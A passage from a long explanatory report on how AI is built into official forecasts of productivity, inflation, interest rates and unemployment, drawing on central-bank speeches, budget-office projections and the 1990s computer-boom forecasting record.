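| White House | At most about 1.3 pp a year, if AI closes the whole gap with the CBO | GDP 3.0% a year | Budget forecast |
| OBR, medium term | 0.2 pp a year by 2031 | Output per hour 1.1% in 2031 | Baseline, October 2026 |
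| OBR, long run | Part of a 0.2 pp rise in TFP growth, made permanent | TFP 1.0%, output per hour 1.5% a year | Central judgement in 50-year projections, July 2026 |
| OBR, higher productivity | Not separated | TFP 1.3% a year | Scenario, July 2026 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, United States | GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075 | Returns almost to trend after adoption | University estimate, 2025 |

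## How AI enters forecasts of inflation and interest rates

Budget offices mostly need to know how much AI will add to output, but central banks also need to know when, because data centres use steel, electricity and electricians' time long before the software running in them makes anyone more productive. In the meantime, AI adds more to demand than to supply, which pushes prices up. Many officials at the US Federal Reserve think this is happening now, though they disagree about how far the price pressure will spread and how long it will last.

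### What the building boom does to prices

Capital spending by the five largest investors in data centres (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) was about $200 billion in 2024 and should approach $1 trillion by 2027, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026). That would be nearly a fifth of US private investment, which is about $5.5 trillion a year.

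These firms compete with everyone else for materials and workers. At the Fed's July 2026 meeting, some officials pointed to large price rises for chips and steel, and to pressure on the prices of smartphones, computers, software and electricity, according to the minutes. Several said that electricians, machinists and engineers in trades connected to the boom were getting notable pay rises. By late October, several officials thought the price pressure had spread beyond the industries that data-centre construction affects directly, according to Lichtenberg's (2026) Fortune article, *Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers*.

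Goldman Sachs economists expect US power prices to rise by nearly 6% a year in 2026 and 2027, after a 6.9% rise in the year to December 2025. They estimate that this adds 0.2 percentage points to inflation in 2026 and 0.15 in 2027, according to Cingari (2026), in *How AI is forcing central banks to rethink inflation and rates*. Data centres should account for about 40% of the growth in power demand over five years. If they cause a similar share of the price rise, AI adds less than 0.1 points a year to inflation through electricity. US inflation was 1.7 points above the Fed's 2% target in late August, so power bills explain very little of the excess.

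AI also raises demand through the stock market. Investors who expect large profits from AI bid up share prices, and shareholders who feel richer spend more. Some Fed officials saw this effect in July, particularly among higher-income households.

Estimates of AI's total effect on demand seem to conflict. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, calculated in November that AI investment had accounted for about 65% of US growth over three quarters, though he said the true share was probably somewhat smaller because firms import many of the chips. But economists at the Minneapolis Fed find that total private investment has been roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018.

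Both can be right, because housebuilding has shrunk while data centres have grown. Mortgage rates of more than 7% have depressed home sales, according to an Associated Press report, *Fed minutes* (Rugaber, 2026), and data centres have raised the price of construction materials. High interest rates are in effect freeing workers and materials for AI investment. If the Fed cut rates and housebuilding recovered, builders would compete with AI investment for those workers and materials. So the flat total is poor evidence that the economy could cope with lower rates.

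### How productivity later lowers costs

The effect on supply runs through unit labour costs, the wages a firm pays for each unit it produces:

$$\text{growth in unit labour costs} \approx \text{wage growth} - \text{growth in output per hour}$$

US hourly earnings rose by 3.5% in the year to June 2026. If output per hour grows by 1.5% a year, unit labour costs rise by 2%, which is consistent with the Fed's target. If AI adds the Bank of Canada's 0.4 points to TFP growth, growth in output per hour rises by 0.6 points once firms have invested to match. Unit labour costs then rise by only 1.4%, and competition pushes firms to pass some of the saving on to customers.

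The effect lasts only until pay rises match the extra output. Unit labour costs then grow by 2% again, and the productivity gain raises real pay instead of lowering inflation. The link between wages and inflation is also loose in practice. Warsh said in August that wage growth had not been a reliable guide to future inflation for a very long time (Warsh (2026), in *In Our Time*).

### Spending the gains before they arrive

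Expected productivity gains can raise inflation even if the forecast is exactly right. Suppose AI will raise potential output by an extra 0.4% a year for ten years. People who are sure of this expect to be about 4% richer by the end, and they may spend some of that gain now by saving less or borrowing more. If total spending rises by 1% in the first year while capacity rises by 0.4%, demand exceeds supply by 0.6% of output, and prices rise.

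Philip Lane, the ECB's chief economist, started from this in a July speech (Lane (2026), in *AI and monetary policy*), then argued that it isn't realistic because households don't know how large the gains will be or how long they will last. Many people adjust their spending slowly out of habit, and a worker who can't tell whether AI will raise her pay or replace her has good reason to wait before spending more. Lane thinks it more plausible that people learn about the gains as they arrive, which would greatly weaken the early inflation. In his account, the main sources of early price pressure are then investment and energy.

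The effect on inflation also depends on who receives the gains. If most of them go to owners of capital, who tend to save more of their income than workers do, spending rises by less. *Bank of Italy says the way AI gains are shared could affect inflation* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that Fabio Panetta, the bank's governor, made a similar argument in September. Workers who expect AI to raise their pay may spend more before the productivity gains are fully visible, while those who fear for their jobs may save more, in which case higher productivity lowers inflation sooner.

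In *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation* (2024), Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements had already tested the role of expectations by simulating an economy of many industries that buy from one another. They gave each industry a permanent rise in productivity based on its exposure to AI.

- When households and firms don't foresee the gains, supply rises first and AI initially lowers inflation. Demand then catches up as incomes grow, and inflation rises moderately.
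- When they foresee the gains fully, they spend and invest in advance, and inflation rises immediately.

The technology is the same in both cases, and only the expectations differ. Forecasters who start from the task-based formula therefore can't tell from exposure and cost savings whether AI will raise or lower inflation in the first few years. In the model, an industry's exposure also has little correlation with how much its output eventually grows. Output grows twice as much when the same total gain goes to industries that make consumer goods as when it goes to those that make investment goods.

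The American data look like a mixture of the two cases. Firms and shareholders are clearly acting on expected gains. Warsh said in August that investment in equipment and intangibles, such as software, had grown by about 9% in a year, and that AI probably accounted for more than half of the growth in capital spending in 2026. Fed staff reported in July that the extra return investors could expect from shares over safe assets was the lowest in recent history outside the dot-com bubble. But real consumer spending had grown by only a little more than 2%, a healthy rate that doesn't suggest households are spending the gains from a boom before they arrive. That pattern fits Lane's account better than the fully anticipated case.

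If AI activity stays concentrated in the United States and China, Lane expects European investment and energy demand to rise relatively little. But global demand sets the prices of chips and commodities, so European firms would still pay more for them, which could add to price pressure in Europe.

### Why a productivity boom can raise interest rates

Many people assume that a productivity boom justifies lower interest rates because it lowers inflation. But it also raises the neutral interest rate, the rate after inflation that neither stimulates nor slows the economy, and this pushes the other way. The standard textbook formula is:

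$$r = \rho + \frac{g}{\sigma}$$

Here r is the neutral rate and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. Impatience is measured by ρ (rho), the extra return people need to put off spending by a year, and σ (sigma) measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another when the interest rate changes.

The formula comes from a household's choice between spending a pound now and saving it. Call its consumption C₁ this year and C₂ next year. In the model, an extra pound is worth C raised to the power −1/σ, so it is worth less to a household that already consumes a lot. The household is content with its saving when a pound spent now is worth as much as that pound plus interest spent next year, after allowing for impatience:

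$$C_1^{-1/\sigma} = \frac{1+r}{1+\rho} \, C_2^{-1/\sigma}$$

Consumption grows at rate g, so C₂ is (1+g) times C₁. Putting that in gives:

$$(1+g)^{1/\sigma} = \frac{1+r}{1+\rho}$$

For small rates this is approximately g/σ = r − ρ, which rearranges to the formula above. People who expect to be richer next year have less reason to save, so the interest rate has to rise to get them to save.

The table gives the neutral rate for two values of σ, assuming that ρ is 0.5% and consumption per person grows 1% a year.

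| Growth in consumption per person | Neutral rate if σ = 1 | Neutral rate if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0%, without AI | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| 1.6%, AI adds 0.6 points | 2.1% | 3.7% |
| 2.5%, AI adds 1.5 points | 3.0% | 5.5% |

The Fed's interest rate was about 3.9% in November, or 1.9% after inflation if people expect prices to rise by 2% a year. With σ at 1 and no AI, the neutral rate is 1.5%, so a rate of 1.9% slows the economy. With the AI gain in the second row, the neutral rate is 2.1%, so the same 1.9% stimulates the economy slightly. A central bank that didn't adjust its estimate of the neutral rate would set looser policy than it intended.

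Lane expects the neutral rate to fall back eventually if AI raises productivity only once, as the task-based formula implies, but to stay higher if AI speeds up research. The CBO already allows for faster productivity growth in its interest-rate projections.

Several things could weaken or reverse AI's upward effect on the neutral rate. The formula uses growth in consumption, and Cristina Arellano, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, notes that technology makes up about 15% of US output but only 7% of consumption, so a boom centred on the technology sector may raise the neutral rate by less. People who worry about their jobs may save more, which would lower it. European investors might move money to the United States and China while European firms pay to use foreign AI, which would lower Europe's neutral rate. Lane also describes a path in which rates are high while firms build up capital,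 then fall sharply once capital is plentiful and most income goes to wealthy savers. A loss of confidence could end such a boom in a crash. Lane concludes that the net effect on the neutral rate is uncertain. Panetta would give more weight to actual movements in activity, demand and inflation than to any estimate of the neutral rate.

Lower rates can still make sense for a time. If supply grows faster than demand, the economy has slack, and a central bank should set its rate below the neutral rate, even if the neutral rate has risen. In the BIS model, supply outgrows demand when people don't expect the productivity gains. The case for cutting rates because of AI therefore depends on households and firms underestimating AI, which is hard to reconcile with close to $1 trillion a year of planned capital spending.

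### The dispute over Warsh's view

Supporters of lower rates often cite Alan Greenspan, the Fed chairman who kept rates down in the 1990s because he expected a productivity boom. In late 2025 Scott Bessent, who ran the search for the next chairman, said the new chairman should be open to doing the same. Kevin Warsh, whom Donald Trump picked for the job in early 2026, had written in the Wall Street Journal that AI would be "a significant disinflationary force", according to the Gulf Times. After the pick, BusinessWorld reported that Trump and Warsh both thought rate cuts were needed.

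The evidence for their side came mainly from early surveys of workers. Researchers using a St. Louis Fed survey of time saved with generative AI estimated that it had raised US labour productivity by as much as 1.3% in the three years after ChatGPT's release, or about 0.4 points a year. Even if none of that gain went into wages, it would lower inflation, which was 3.7% in August 2026, by only a few tenths of a point.

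Other Fed officials pointed to the demand AI was already placing on resources. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said in November 2025 that data centres compete with other production for land, energy and other inputs. By June 2026 some officials saw clearer evidence of AI investment raising demand for workers and equipment than of widespread productivity gains, according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026). Panetta likewise described upward pressure on prices in the countries at the technological frontier until supply expands.

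Warsh has moved towards them on timing. At his confirmation hearing in April, he said policymakers could not yet rely on the productivity gains. In July, two months after taking office, he told senators that AI would probably raise measured prices over the following 12 months, as Axios' *Warsh* (2026) reported. At Jackson Hole in August, he said the Fed should focus mainly on prices and that his productivity task force's findings would not affect current decisions. In October, he linked the surge in AI investment to inflation pressure (Almazora (2026), *Warsh touts US economic resilience, keeps coy on next rate move*). He still believes AI will eventually lower inflation. The columnist Jonathan Levin calls this a long-run bet (Levin (2026), *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*), which seems right.

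Warsh still disagrees with some colleagues about whether the price rises count as inflation. He told the senators that a one-time change in prices isn't necessarily inflationary, because supply responds. If computers and phones make up 3% of consumer spending and AI demand raises their prices by 10%, the price index rises by 0.3%. Annual inflation is 0.3 points higher for a year, and then the effect drops out even if the Fed does nothing.

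That works for a single jump, but data-centre spending is still climbing, so the next jump may come before the last one has dropped out. Several officials said in July that successive supply shocks had kept delaying the return to 2%. After more than five years of above-target inflation, firms may also have become used to raising prices. Fed governor Christopher Waller said in November that businesses increasingly seemed willing to pass on higher costs and thought customers could handle price rises of about 3%.

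The Fed has raised interest rates rather than cut them. Its rate was 3.5–3.75% in January, when Warsh was the president's choice for chairman, and the committee held it there at his first two meetings in the job, the second time by a vote of 9 to 3. In September the committee voted unanimously to raise the rate to 3.75–4%, the first rise in more than three years. Supporters of cuts base their case on strong productivity, and the committee's September statement described productivity as "strong", according to EY's *FOMC Meeting, September 15-16*. The committee held the rate in October, although Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Fed, voted for another rise. Nearly all officials expected a quarter-point increase at the meeting on 8–9 December.

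Paul Donovan, an economist at the Swiss bank UBS, thinks the Fed's interest rates have little effect on AI-related demand. To offset the inflationary pressure from that demand, he argues, the Fed would have to create near-recessionary conditions in the parts of the economy that do respond to interest rates, such as households with mortgages and small firms that borrow to pay their staff. If he is right, a forecast that includes strong AI investment should also include higher interest rates and weaker housebuilding.

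### What official inflation forecasts contain

In July, Fed staff attributed the rise in inflation over the previous year to tariffs, higher energy and input costs from the conflict in the Middle East, and the surge in demand from the AI buildout. They thought tariffs and AI explained most of the faster rise in the prices of goods other than food and energy. The minutes don't separate the two effects, so AI's share is unclear.

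The staff expected inflation to fall in the second half of 2026, step down again in 2027 and reach about 2% in 2028. They attributed this to lower petrol prices and the fading effects of tariffs and the conflict, not to productivity gains from AI. As in June, AI appears in the staff forecast mostly as a source of demand, and unemployment ends 2028 a little below its longer-run rate. Cook's expectation of modest disinflation within a few years goes further than anything in the staff's summary.

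Recent data have cast doubt on the forecast. The staff expected core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, to slow modestly after June, when it was about 3.3% over 12 months. In November Waller put it at an annual rate of about 3.5% over the latest three months. Three months is a short period, but the October minutes show that the "vast majority" of officials worried inflation could persist even if petrol prices kept falling and the effects of tariffs and the AI buildout faded. If that worry is right, even an accurate forecast of AI's effect on prices would leave most of the Fed's inflation problem unexplained.

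Forecasts for energy are more specific. An IMF working paper that Lane cites has scenarios in which AI raises US electricity prices by up to 8.6% by 2030, or about 1.7% a year over five years. Electricity makes up roughly 2.5% of the US consumer price index, so this would add about 0.04 percentage points a year to inflation, excluding any effect through firms' costs. In the extreme case where gas supplies all the power for AI data centres, ECB staff found that European gas prices could rise by around 9% by 2026, with the data centres accounting for only about 2 percentage points of that.

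These figures cover one input at a time, but a central bank needs the net effect on the whole economy. BIS economists pointed out in a July 2026 bulletin that AI changes demand and supply at the same time, which makes the usual signals harder to read. When GDP grows faster than expected, a forecaster who attributes the growth to data-centre spending will predict higher inflation, while one who attributes it to productivity will predict lower inflation. Job market data would normally help tell the two cases apart, because an overheating economy tends to run short of workers, but AI may also change how many workers firms need.

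## How AI enters forecasts of jobs and wages

Official forecasters expect AI to raise output per hour but leave long-run unemployment almost unchanged. The CBO projects a US unemployment rate of 4.2% from 2032, and the OBR assumes a British rate of just over 4% for the next 50 years. In effect, they assume that people who lose work to AI will find other jobs about as quickly as unemployed people do now.

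### How saved hours turn into jobs

Suppose ten accountants prepare 1,000 tax returns a month, and AI lets each prepare 25% more. Eight can now do the work of ten. If the firm cuts its price, clients may buy more. The firm needs all ten accountants again if clients buy 25% more returns, and about nine if they buy 10% more. Clients who buy the same number still pay less and can spend the difference elsewhere, so other firms hire. AI can also lead to new kinds of work. Fed governor Lisa Cook pointed out in February 2026 that 60% of today's occupations did not exist in 1940.

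AI's effect on jobs depends heavily on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a job market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. Unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points when AI cost 70% of the human wage. It rose by 9.2 points when AI cost as much as a person, because firms expand only when AI is cheap. At that higher price, firms dismissed nobody but filled vacancies with AI, which left fewer openings for people looking for work. The figures come from an invented economy, but the simulation shows that AI can raise unemployment without layoffs.

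### The unemployment rate at which inflation is stable

The *equilibrium* or *natural* rate of unemployment is the rate at which inflation is stable. When unemployment is below this rate, firms compete for scarce workers and push up pay, and when it is higher, pay growth slows. The rate is above zero because people need time to move between jobs.

In the simplest model, unemployment settles where the number of people losing jobs equals the number finding them:

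$$u = \frac{s}{s + f}$$

Here u is the unemployment rate, s the rate at which jobs end and f the rate at which unemployed people find work. In the United States an unemployed person had about a 28% chance of finding a job each month in 2019, which makes f about 3.94 a year. If s is 0.207, meaning that roughly a fifth of jobs end each year, unemployment is 5%.

The formula doesn't include output per hour, so AI could double output per hour and leave unemployment at 5%, provided that jobs ended no more often and people found new ones as fast as before. But if the monthly chance of finding a job fell from 28% to 23%, unemployment would rise to about 6.2% with no extra layoffs.

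### What the official forecasts assume

In its February 2026 baseline, the CBO (2026) expects unemployment to fall in the same years that wider use of AI speeds up productivity growth. In March, the OBR forecast that British unemployment would peak in 2026 and then return to its estimated equilibrium, according to a summary by the tax consultancy Ross Martin (2026).

| | CBO, United States | OBR, Britain |
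|---|---|---|
| Unemployment in 2026 | 4.6% | 5.3% at its peak |
| Unemployment later | 4.2% from 2032 | 4.1% by 2030, then just over 4% for 50 years |
| Share of adults working or seeking work | 62.5% in 2025, 61.9% in 2036 | About 64% until 2055, about 61% by 2075 |

The falls in the last row come mainly from ageing. The OBR projects participation age group by age group, and its model has no built-in response to wages or the economic cycle. The CBO also expects US employers to add only about 31,000 jobs a month in 2027, against 105,000 in 2026. The main reason is that the labour force will barely grow, rather than AI.

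The forecasters' method makes them unlikely to predict a large change in unemployment. The OBR estimates the equilibrium rate from past trends, recent developments in the job market and policy announcements, so AI will affect the estimate mostly after it has affected the data. History supports the assumption that unemployment will change little. Alexopoulos (2026) notes in *AI is knocking* that offices that lost typists and switchboard operators to computers also gained IT departments, and that computerisation did not reduce the total number of jobs.

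The productivity forecasts also depend on whether displaced workers find other work. The task-based formula counts an hour that AI saves as a gain because the worker can use it to produce something else. If the worker stays unemployed, output per hour still rises but total output doesn't. If a forecasting office raised both its estimate of the AI gain and its long-run unemployment rate, its forecasts of GDP and tax revenue would therefore rise by less than the productivity gain alone would imply.

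AcademicJobs, a recruitment site, said in an article on the OBR's March forecast that the equilibrium unemployment rate could be as high as 5.5% if firms replace workers with AI. The site is a weak source, but the figure is useful for scale. It is 1.4 points above the OBR's estimate, which would mean about 1.5% fewer people in work. With the OBR's weight of two-thirds on hours, potential output would be about 1% lower, as much as AI adds in five years at 0.2 points a year.

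The OBR forecasts wage growth by adding growth in output per hour to growth in prices. Over 50 years, that is 1.4% plus 2.2% a year, or 3.7% when calculated from unrounded figures. The forecast therefore assumes that any gain in output per hour from AI raises real pay by the same percentage. If profits took a growing share, both pay and tax revenue would lag behind output.

A forecast of average pay also does not show who gains. Fed governor Michael Barr (2026) reviewed the evidence on this in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* In workplace trials, AI helped the least experienced workers most, which would narrow pay gaps, but people with high incomes use AI more, which would widen them. Barr found little sign so far that AI had affected wage growth or inequality.

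### A model in which a fifth of jobs disappear

Ping Wang, of Washington University in St Louis, and Tsz-Nga Wong, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, built a model in which AI directly raises the rate at which jobs end (*Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, 2025). In the model, employment falls by 23%, from 95% of the labour force to about 73%, and half of the loss comes within five years. Output per worker eventually rises to more than four times its starting level.

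AI in the model learns from the people who use it, so its capability grows faster when more people work. It also deteriorates at a fixed rate:

$$\text{growth in AI capability} = \mu H - \delta$$

H is the share of people in work, μ (mu) is the speed at which AI learns from them, and δ (delta) is the speed at which AI deteriorates. As AI becomes more capable, a firm more often gets a chance to replace a worker. When it does, the two try to agree on a lower wage, and the worker loses the job if no wage suits both.

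Employment falls until the remaining workers teach AI just enough to offset its deterioration. At that point μH = δ, so H = δ/μ = 0.462/0.632, or about 0.73. Once firms replace workers, the long-run loss therefore depends only on δ and μ, and neither value is well supported.

- Wang and Wong derive μ from a setting that engineers use when they train AI models, which controls how far a model adjusts at each step. They take a typical value of 0.001 and apply it once for every hour that people work with AI. There is no obvious reason why this setting should measure how fast AI picks up an office job. They report that it ranges from 0.0001 to 0.01. At 0.01, the same formula leaves about 7% of people in work. At 0.0001, AI deteriorates faster than it learns and never takes off.
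- They set δ by assuming that AI loses half its capability every 18 months, citing Moore's law. But Moore's law describes how fast computer chips improve. Their alternative, an error rate of 4% a month, reduces the employment loss to about 19%.

In Wang and Wong's model, whether firms replace workers with AI depends on the cost of doing so. They put this cost at 0.43% of a worker's output by dividing business spending on generative AI by total sales. That average includes firms that use no AI, so it is likely to be far below the cost of having AI do a whole job. If the cost is higher and firms have more bargaining power, the model has another possible outcome, in which firms use the threat of AI to hold down wages but keep their staff. In that case, AI improves without limit and employment rises slightly.

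Wang and Wong report that their model and the Goldman Sachs forecast both give 7%. But output per worker in the model rises by about 7% a year, or 103% in ten years, while Goldman Sachs forecast a total gain in world GDP of 7% over a decade. The model's job losses therefore come with productivity growth many times faster than in any official baseline.

The timing also looks wrong. If the model starts with ChatGPT's release in late 2022, most of the 11.5-point loss in its first five years should have happened by February 2026, when US unemployment was 4.3%. In the model's long run, AI replaces each worker almost twice a year, so the average job lasts less than six months, though people who lose a job find another faster than they do today. In recent data, the job market is nearly the reverse, with few layoffs and slow hiring.

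### What the data show about exposed workers

Bank of Canada staff compared the job-finding rates of workers in the occupations most and least exposed to AI. Between 2015 and 2019, the rates differed by 2.2 percentage points. By 2025 the gap had widened to 13.9 points, to the disadvantage of exposed workers, according to The Logic, a Canadian business news site. The rate at which people lost or left their jobs hardly differed. In the formula, f has fallen for exposed workers and s has not risen. The staff cautioned that AI alone may not explain the change.

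The best-known American study, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found a similar pattern in records from the payroll company ADP. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly. The result holds after accounting for shocks to individual firms, so it doesn't come only from technology companies shrinking after a hiring spree.

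The 13% is a relative decline. If employment fell by 6% in exposed occupations and rose by 8% in the others, the difference would be 13% in relative terms. Young workers in highly exposed occupations are also a small group. If they held one job in fifty, a 13% fall in their employment would remove about 0.26% of all jobs, which could easily go unnoticed in economy-wide figures.

Other researchers find little or no effect. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment*, a commentary by economists, reports that Martha Gimbel and colleagues found the US mix of occupations had stayed broadly stable. Both findings can be true, because a firm that hires fewer junior programmers and keeps its senior ones barely changes the share of programmers in the workforce. Barr cited work by Menaka Hampole and colleagues, who found that AI replaces labour in particular tasks but has had only a small effect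 on total employment. Workers moved to tasks that AI doesn't do, and firms hired in other areas. The Danish records mentioned earlier also suggest little or no effect.

Surveys of firms are consistent with the studies that find small effects. Almost 90% of Canadian businesses that had adopted AI by 2025 reported no effect on staffing, about 6% reported cuts and about 4% new jobs, according to Alexopoulos. Since only 12% of firms used AI, fewer than 1% of all firms had cut jobs because of it. The survey counts firms, so a bank that cuts thousands of jobs counts the same as a café that cuts one. In a New York Fed survey, some firms using AI planned to hire less, but a much larger share planned to retrain their staff.

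Hiring for entry-level jobs exposed to AI has probably weakened, and AI is probably part of the reason, but there is no good evidence yet of an effect on total employment. Most of the data end in 2025, before the release of current AI systems, which can complete much longer tasks without help.

### Why a central bank can't easily tell the difference

Suppose unemployment rises from 4.2% to 5.2%. If it rises because customers are spending less, the increase is *cyclical*, and the central bank can cut interest rates so that spending recovers and firms rehire. If it rises because firms have automated work and the people who did it lack the skills for the jobs on offer, the increase is *structural*, and the equilibrium unemployment rate may now be 5.2%. Cutting interest rates then raises spending, but firms compete for the same qualified workers and inflation goes up. A column in The Logic pointed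 out that a firm that has decided to automate its programming won't hire more programmers because interest rates are lower.

Canada's recent rise in unemployment is hard to classify. In *Canada's labour market*, a May 2026 speech, Bank of Canada deputy governor Nicolas Vincent described unemployment rising from about 5% in early 2023 to 6.9% while layoffs stayed low. The cause was slow hiring, for which Vincent gave several explanations. The Bank had raised interest rates sharply in 2022 and 2023, firms were unsure about US tariffs, and they were holding on to experienced staff ahead of a wave of retirements. AI may also have reduced the number of entry-level jobs.

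Unemployment among Canadians aged 15 to 24 rose from 9% in 2022 to more than 14%. Young people tend to work in shops and leisure, which suffer first in a slowdown. Many also arrived from abroad between 2022 and 2024 and competed for the same jobs. Vincent noted that youth unemployment had risen more in Canada than in the United States, where firms appear to use AI more. That is good reason to think Canadian conditions matter more than AI, though it doesn't rule AI out.

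In the 1970s, US policymakers thought the economy had slack that wasn't there and kept interest rates too low, which the economist Athanasios Orphanides considers the main underlying cause of that decade's inflation. Money and Banking compared early estimates of the US output gap since 1993 with current ones and found an average revision of 1.2 percentage points. In 21 of 111 quarters, the early estimate had the wrong sign.

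Fed official Cook warned in February that the Fed might be unable to reduce unemployment caused by AI without adding to inflation. Her colleague Barr said that a lasting loss of demand for many kinds of work could mean higher unemployment even in a healthy economy, and that monetary policy couldn't fix it. Both thought other policies would be needed, and Cook mentioned education and workforce policy. Wang and Wong propose a subsidy for jobs at risk from AI.

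But lower interest rates may reduce some of the unemployment that AI causes. *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy* (Brault, Haghighi and Yang, 2026), by two Bank of Canada economists and a co-author, models an economy in which prices change slowly and employers rarely cut pay. In the model, AI reduces demand for labour at first, even when it only makes workers more productive. Firms that are slow to lower prices don't sell enough extra output to keep everyone busy, and wages don't fall to make up for it. Unemployment then rises unless the central bank responds. The economy is short of spending, as in an ordinary slowdown, even though AI caused the shortage. A central bank that treated all AI-related job losses as structural would leave some people out of work unnecessarily.

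The unemployment rate alone can't separate cyclical from structural unemployment, and economists in one survey expected it to differ little between slow and rapid AI progress. Money and Banking suggests tracking how many people move into and out of jobs instead, which would show whether fewer people are finding work or more are losing it. Vincent's test is whether long-term unemployment falls when the economy picks up. If it does, the cause was probably cyclical, and if it doesn't, the cause was probably structural. But the Bank has to set interest rates before this evidence arrives.

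## The computer boom of the 1990s, with steam and electricity for comparison

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American firms had been buying computers for three decades, yet output per hour was growing at about half the rate of the 1950s and early 1960s. Growth picked up around 1995, and for several years official forecasters underestimated it by a percentage point or more. Computers are the only general-purpose technology to have arrived while such forecasters had modern statistics.

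### Growth before and after 1995

From 1973 to 1995, output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew by about 1.4% a year. On the data available in early 2004, it grew by an average of 2.4% a year from 1996 to 2000 and 2.9% a year from 1996 to 2003.

Chip and computer makers became much more productive, which counts as TFP growth in the growth-accounting identity. Their prices fell, so other firms bought more computers, which raised capital per hour, the other part of the identity. In *Raising the Speed Limit*, Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000) found that output grew nearly two percentage points faster in the late 1990s than early in the decade, and attributed this to rapid capital accumulation, faster TFP growth and a surge in hours worked.

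### What the forecasters projected

The CBO publishes its long-run projection each winter, and the figures here come from *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004). The Fed staff's estimates of trend growth come from *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth (1985-2003)* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2010), which took them from transcripts of the rate-setting committee's meetings and gives no staff figure for 1995 or 1996. The table compares both sets of figures with average growth from the year of the projection to 2003. A negative error means the projection was too low.

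| Year | CBO projection | Fed staff trend estimate | Average growth from that year to 2003 | CBO error | Fed staff error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3% | – | 2.7% | −1.4 pp | – |
| 1996 | 1.2% | – | 2.9% | −1.7 pp | – |
| 1997 | 1.2% | 0.9% (February) | 3.0% | −1.8 pp | −2.1 pp |
| 1998 | 1.5% | 1.5% (May) | 3.2% | −1.7 pp | −1.7 pp |
| 1999 | 1.8% | 2.25% (June) | 3.3% | −1.5 pp | −1.1 pp |
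| 2000 | 2.3% | 3.0% (February) | 3.5% | −1.2 pp | −0.5 pp |

The table makes the errors look somewhat larger than they were. The CBO was projecting about eleven years ahead, and growth in 2002 and 2003 was unusually fast. Its 1996 projection was 1.2 points too low when measured only against 1996 to 2000. In late 1999 US statisticians also changed how they calculate GDP, which raised measured growth by 0.4 points a year for 1987 to 1994 and 0.2 points for 1995 to 1998. Earlier forecasters could not have allowed for that change. Even so, the CBO's error in 1996 was about one point a year, ten times what it now adds for AI.

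Other forecasters did no better. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers projected 1.2% or 1.3% every year from 1995 to 1999, then 2.0% in 2000. Private economists' forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters averaged between 1.4% and 1.7% until 1999, then jumped to 2.4%. Averaging the forecasts would not have helped, because they were all wrong in the same direction.

Fed staff also forecast actual productivity growth over the following four quarters. Anderson and Kliesen found that these forecasts were again too low more often than too high, and by larger amounts. Much of the error came from forecasting too little GDP growth.

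Once the staff accepted that growth had risen, they quickly raised their estimate, from 1.5% in May 1998 to 3.5% in August 2000. After the recession of 2001 they cut it to about 2% for that year and 1.5% for 2002. Output per hour rose 4.8% in 2002. Some of that was the usual rebound after a recession, but the staff had again cut their estimate just before a strong year.

### Why the statistics arrived late

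The data available to forecasters in 1997 did not show a boom. The table shows how statisticians revised their estimates of growth in output per hour.

| Growth in | First estimate, the following January | Estimate in January 2000 | Estimate in early 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 1996 | 0.7% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| 1997 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| 1998 | 2.1% | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| 1999 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

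The revision to the 1996 figure matters most. In early 1997 the official figures showed productivity growth of 0.2% in 1995 and 0.7% in 1996, so productivity seemed to be slowing. Two years later the 1996 figure had been revised to 2.5%.

Edge and her colleagues tested whether forecasters responded sensibly to the data they had. They used a simple rule for updating an estimate of trend growth each year:

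$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + 0.115 \times (\text{latest growth} - \text{old estimate})$$

If the old estimate is 1.3% and output per hour then grows by 2.5%, the new estimate is about 1.4%. If growth stays at 2.5%, the estimate takes nearly six years to close half the gap. The rule gives new data little weight because productivity growth varies a lot from year to year. In the model behind the rule, 0.115 is the best weight when the noise in a typical year is about eight times as large as the change in the trend. Nobody knows the right weight with much precision, and the 90% range around one published estimate includes zero, which would mean ignoring new data entirely.

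The rule tracked the professional forecasts closely, including their dip in 1997 and their rise in 2000. Edge and colleagues then ran it on the revised figures, which forecasters did not have at the time. The estimate for early 1997 rose from 1.0% to 1.7%, so bad data explain a good part of the early error. But by early 2000 both versions gave 1.9%, nearly half a point below average growth over the previous four years.

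Forecasters were just as slow to adjust when growth fell. The Council of Economic Advisers lowered its estimate of trend growth from 2.8% in 1970 to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979, although the slowdown had begun in the early 1970s.

Slow learning may even have prolonged the boom. In a model that Edge and her colleagues built, people who immediately recognise faster productivity growth expect to be richer, so interest rates jump, and investment and employment fall. When people learn gradually, they attribute the first good years to luck, long-term rates rise slowly, and firms invest and hire for years, which looks much more like the late 1990s.

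Statistical tests were also slow to detect changes in productivity growth. A standard test for a single break, run on data up to 2003, gave a result that would occur about 10% of the time if there had been no break. That is weak evidence, even though the data covered more than half a century and included two large shifts.

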